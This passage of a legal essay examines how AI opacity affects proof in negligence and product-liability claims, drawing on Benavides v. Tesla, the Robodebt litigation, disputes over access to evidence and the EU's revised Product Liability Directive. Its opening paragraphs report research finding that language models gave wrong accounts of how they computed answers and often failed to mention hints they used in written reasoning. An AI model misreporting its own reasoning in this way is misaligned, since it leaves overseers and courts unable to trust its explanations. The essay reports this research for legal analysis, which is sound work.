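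Newer methods look inside the network, but they also had limits in 2025. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI developer, traced the internal steps one of its language models took to produce answers, and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model's own explanations of its answers were sometimes wrong. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but the trace showed a different method.

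Written reasoning, which many models now produce before they answer, is not a reliable record either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Later models may do better. The finding matters for cars because some explanation tools for automated driving produce sentences such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", an example from Pattinson and her co-authors. A judge will find such a sentence much easier to follow than a heat map, and may trust it too readily.

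### Design defects

In a claim for a design defect, the evidence would concern the car more than the company. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, finds Australia's test of public expectations too vague for systems that consumers cannot understand, though he notes that courts use technical standards to make it more definite. Australia's vehicle rules require automatic emergency braking, and proof that the car did not meet them would be strong evidence of a defect, even without an explanation of the network. Where no clear standard exists, Nguyen proposes that courts weigh the safety benefit of a specific alternative design against its cost, any loss of usefulness and any new dangers. This test would be more orderly, but it could make the claim harder to prove. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* warns that it may not be feasible for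 a victim to prove an alternative design. Under this test, the rerun on a retrained system would become evidence of the defect as well as of causation.

### Inferring negligence without an explanation

Sometimes a claimant does not need an explanation. Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a court infer negligence from the accident. *Res Ipsa Loquitur* (2000), an article in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, describes it as ordinary circumstantial evidence for a claimant who does not know the precise cause. The usual conditions are that the cause is unexplained, that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused the damage.

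In some places the rule can require the defendant to disprove negligence, but its effect in Australia is weaker. In *Schellenberg v Tunnel Holdings Pty Ltd* (2000), a hose carrying compressed air came off its coupling and struck a worker. He lost in the High Court of Australia because hoses can come loose without anyone's negligence. The judges treated the rule as a form of reasoning that a court may use, and the burden of proof stays with the claimant throughout.

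The umbrella accident does not fit the conditions well. A court can infer negligence only from the kinds of accident it knows something about, and few judges know how often a carefully built neural network misses a pedestrian. In a 1971 case about a broken wire rope, a judge of the High Court of Australia refused to infer negligence because the behaviour of wire ropes was outside common knowledge. The behaviour of neural networks is even further outside it. If Selbst is right that some errors are statistically certain however careful the developer is, the second condition may not be met even when an expert explains the technology.

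Control is also a problem, because a driver-assistance system leaves a human driver in charge and a jury may blame both the driver and the manufacturer, as one did in the 2025 Benavides verdict against Tesla. A possible innocent explanation can be enough to defeat the inference of carelessness. Mondaq's *Res ipsa loquitor argument is no lay down misère* reports a road-accident decision in which an insurer failed to prove that a driver was careless, partly because he might have had a "micro-sleep".

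The rule works better for more obvious failures, such as a fully driverless car that mounts an empty pavement in daylight. It also discourages claimants from offering partial explanations. If the woman's expert proves that the umbrella caused the low score, the accident is no longer unexplained, and she may lose the inference of negligence before she has enough evidence to prove it directly.

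## How the paper was received and what later cases and laws show

Few scholars have cited *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*. In April 2026 the citation index OpenAlex listed ten works that cite it, and Crossref, which relies on publishers' records, listed eight. Fraser is one of those who cite it. The paper seems to have attracted no sustained critique, so the most useful tests of its thesis are Fraser's later work and the cases and laws that developed independently of it.

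In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) place the 2022 paper and *Liability regimes in the age of AI* in a small literature on evidence and civil procedure in AI cases. They complain that most legal scholars explain why existing law fits AI badly and then call for regulation, which does nothing for people who have already been harmed.

### Fraser's later work

Fraser's doubts about isolating the technical cause of an accident draw on "system safety", a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in how people design, run and supervise a whole system. In *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), Fraser and Nicolas Suzor use this approach to treat an AI hazard as a set of technical and social conditions, including what the product lets people do, where they use it and how the companies behind it are organised.

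This keeps the earlier idea that a maker's fault lies in its process, as in the bottling plant, but changes what a claimant has to explain. In the umbrella accident, an expert following the 2022 approach would ask why the system scored the woman at 0.20, and then what that proves about breach or causation. Fraser and Suzor would probably start with the decision to sell the system for use on suburban streets at dusk. They would also ask what each company in the supply chain could foresee. For example, the supplier of the vision network may know that it makes errors on unusual outlines, while only the carmaker knows where its customers drive.

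How hard causation is to prove also depends on which breach the woman alleges. If she alleges that the developer trained the network on too few examples of umbrellas, she has to show what a better network would have done. If she alleges that the developer should not have let the system run on that street at all, she has to show what the driver would have done without it. The parties may dispute that too, but a jury can judge it without a computer scientist's help.

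Fraser and Zahra Stardust, a lecturer in communication at QUT, interviewed 20 Australian litigators, advocates and scholars about suing over automated decisions. They recruited participants through their own networks and then through referrals, so most were already sympathetic to such lawsuits, but opinions still varied. One participant, then at the consumer group CHOICE, called litigation "the last stop" after all other advocacy has failed.

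The litigators described choosing a claim to suit the facts they could prove, whereas Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell had taken the claim as given and asked which explanation would fit it. Several participants liked negligence because it can lead to damages, has adapted to new technology before and does not require proof of the defendant's intent. One said it was easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist, even when prejudice had caused the negligence.

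The litigators worried less about opacity than about paying for the case. Lizzie O'Shea, a public interest solicitor, thought a claimant would probably need an expert to analyse the code and explain the machine learning, but did not consider this particularly difficult. Others were confident that they could find experts. A losing party in Australia may have to pay the winner's legal costs, and in a class action the lead claimant alone carries that risk, although the whole class shares any winnings. Fraser and Stardust point to Britain's protective costs orders, which limit this risk in public interest cases, as a possible model.

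Their main example of success is the class action over Robodebt, an automated scheme the Australian government used to demand repayment of supposed welfare debts. The government agreed to repay over A$751 million and withdraw more than A$1 billion in debt notices. Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, a method that is easy to explain and obviously wrong for anyone with irregular work. The case therefore offers little guidance on neural networks, and it set no binding precedent because the parties settled.

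### The case for doing without explanations

Claimants who can succeed by challenging a company's decisions may seldom need to explain its software. Abungu's test of foreseeability supports this view because it does not depend on exactly how the harm came about. Fraser's example of the companion chatbot also supports it. Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that people attribute feelings to even very simple chat programs and become attached to them, so the company can foresee the danger regardless of what its model computes. Fraser cites an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that relied on claims of failure to warn and careless marketing.

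The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes a similar view. According to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, it expects AI to cause the courts no greater difficulty than earlier inventions did, because judges can extend existing rules by analogy. That is plausible as a prediction about legal doctrine, but even under rules that everyone considers adequate, a claimant can lose for lack of evidence if an expert costs too much or a log file is missing.

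Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell could accept much of this, since their thesis implies that a claim about warnings calls for evidence about warnings. The disagreement would be over cases in which the claimant argues, as the Texas police officers did, that the software itself should have performed better. Evidence of careless marketing would not help the officers, who had bought nothing and read no advertisement, unless they could show that the marketing had influenced the driver.

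### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury decided a case of this kind in August 2025. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

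Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim, leaving the claims of design defect and failure to warn. The claimants' main expert on these points was Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the American road safety regulator. She criticised Tesla's warnings to drivers and its failure to confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was meant for limited-access highways, but McGee was able to use it on a road with cross traffic. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. McGee admitted fault but said he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake.

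The claimants also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video that the car recorded in the seconds before the impact. An expert they hired recovered both, and Tesla said it had honestly believed it did not have them. If the claimants had not been able to pay for the expert's work, the jury would have known much less about what happened.

The jury held Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

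The jurors probably did not need an explanation of the neural network, because they could compare the manual with the road and decide that a safer design would have switched Autopilot off there. Causation was harder, because McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. But that question was about his trust in Autopilot, and he could testify about it himself. The recovered data showed what the car had recorded but did not explain why the network responded as it did. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which of these points persuaded them.

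*Benavides* therefore supports the 2022 paper's thesis, but suggests that technical explanations may matter less than the paper's subject implies. The case may be a poor guide to accidents involving fully driverless cars, where no driver's misplaced trust will connect the company's marketing to the crash and the claimant will have to say more about the software.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she said that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case appears to still be pending.

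Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. As Electrek reported in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of three states want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If it does neither, they want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share.

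A business coalition submitted the brief that bears most on proof. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes the brief as opposing any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, claimants may no longer be able to rely on a missing safeguard, such as a limit on which roads Autopilot can use. They would have to show that the existing software performed badly, which would require the technical evidence that the *Benavides* jury could largely do without.

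Most such disputes never reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled another suit over a death involving Autopilot (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A settlement may compensate the family, but no court then rules on what evidence is enough. Terry Carney, an expert in social security law whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed, warned that a powerful defendant can settle cases one at a time to hide a wider problem.

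### Who controls the evidence

The fight over Tesla's crash data fits a pattern that Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof". A company that holds the evidence can demand that the claimant justify her request for it, which she cannot do without seeing it. The company has the model, its training data, its documentation and its logs. It also usually has more expertise, computing power and software tools than the claimant, who may have no means of running a huge network even if she receives it.

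Their clearest figures concern TrueAllele, a program that American prosecutors use to interpret mixed DNA samples. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and the court refused to order disclosure in 21. The test the court applied for scientific evidence made little difference. In one California case, the judges relied on published studies that the program's developer had largely produced. A New Jersey court pointed out that he had written six of the seven studies before it, and ordered disclosure.

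Someone suing a carmaker may face less difficulty than the figures suggest. Nearly all of these disputes arose in criminal cases, where discovery is usually narrower than in civil ones, and the developer was not a party. The three successful requests were also among the more recent. Each relied on errors that experts had found by examining comparable software, so one disclosure can help later claimants obtain another.

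Civil claimants have had other problems getting and keeping evidence. In a suit alleging that Workday's hiring software discriminates, the company said the applicants' records belonged to the employers who use the software, and the employers told the claimants to ask Workday. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's side spent more than 150 hours searching training data on computers OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's engineers then erased the results from one of the computers. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the folder structure and file names that made it useful.

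Opacity occasionally helps the claimant. Teachers in Houston sued their school district over a secret program that scored their performance. Their expert saw part of the source code but could not reproduce the scores. That would have been a serious weakness in a negligence claim, but the teachers claimed that the district had denied them a fair procedure, and a judge let this claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores.

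Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for disputes over access. The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her case, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company holds. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, which is the minimum access needed to "reproduce the elements of the cause of action". The request passes if

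benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

The benefit is what the claimant would otherwise have to spend to get equivalent access. The risk is the company's possible loss, adjusted for how likely it is. The company may offer a safer substitute if it would serve the claimant equally well.

Invented numbers for the umbrella accident illustrate the second step. Suppose the baseline access would cost the woman $2 million to replicate and creates a 1% risk of a $20 million loss for the developer. The expected loss is $200,000, so the ratio is 10. If she also wants training data worth $4.5 million to her, and this raises the expected loss to $300,000, the ratio is 15 and the request passes. A demand for all the company's code and data might be worth $30 million to her but create an expected loss of $10 million, so it fails with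 a ratio of only 3.

The formula measures benefit by the cost of replacement, so a dataset that is expensive to collect scores highly even if it adds little to the woman's case. The first step should exclude irrelevant requests, but the formula does not distinguish well between useful and essential evidence.

That first step could also cause trouble when the system is a neural network, because the developer may truthfully say that its own engineers cannot explain the low score. If the woman's claim depends on that explanation, she could not prove it even with the developer's access, and her request fails. It can succeed if she instead asks for what she needs to retrain the network and replay the accident. She would have to decide what each element of her claim requires before making the request, much as Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell advise. Cen and her co-authors do not cite the 2022 paper,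 so the similarity is not evidence that it influenced them.

### The EU's presumptions and Australia's position

European lawmakers have gone further and changed what the claimant must prove. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so a car sold before then stays under the 1985 rules.

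The directive addresses secrecy by letting a claimant ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, provided she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could be more useful to a claimant than millions of unexplained network weights.

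If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once the claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.

Another presumption applies when the claimant, even after disclosure, still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its causal link to the damage, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. She then need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court presumes whichever she could not otherwise prove. Under the directive's preamble, she does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics, or how they make causation harder to prove, to show excessive difficulty.

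How much this helps depends on what "likely" means. In countries where judges normally demand near certainty, it should make a real difference. In Ireland, where the ordinary standard is already the balance of probabilities, it may add little unless the courts read "likely" as a lower standard.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the umbrella accident, the developer might retrain the network and show that the improved version would also have missed the woman. Technical explanation would still matter, but the developer, which already has the data and the computers, would have to pay for it.

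The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it would not have helped someone who overpaid for a hotel room. It also does not change the law of negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants in fault-based cases disclosure rights and a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

Australia's law on safety defects, which was modelled on Europe's 1985 directive, contains no such presumptions. In September 2024 the government consulted on "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI, but the proposal stalled early in 2025, and a national plan that December relied mainly on existing laws. The guardrails would probably have required developers to assess risks, document their systems and keep logs. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor whom Fraser and Stardust quote, said that such rules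 create a "paper trail" that people can use to enforce other laws. Without such rules, an Australian claimant who wins an order for disclosure may find that the developer never kept the records she needs.
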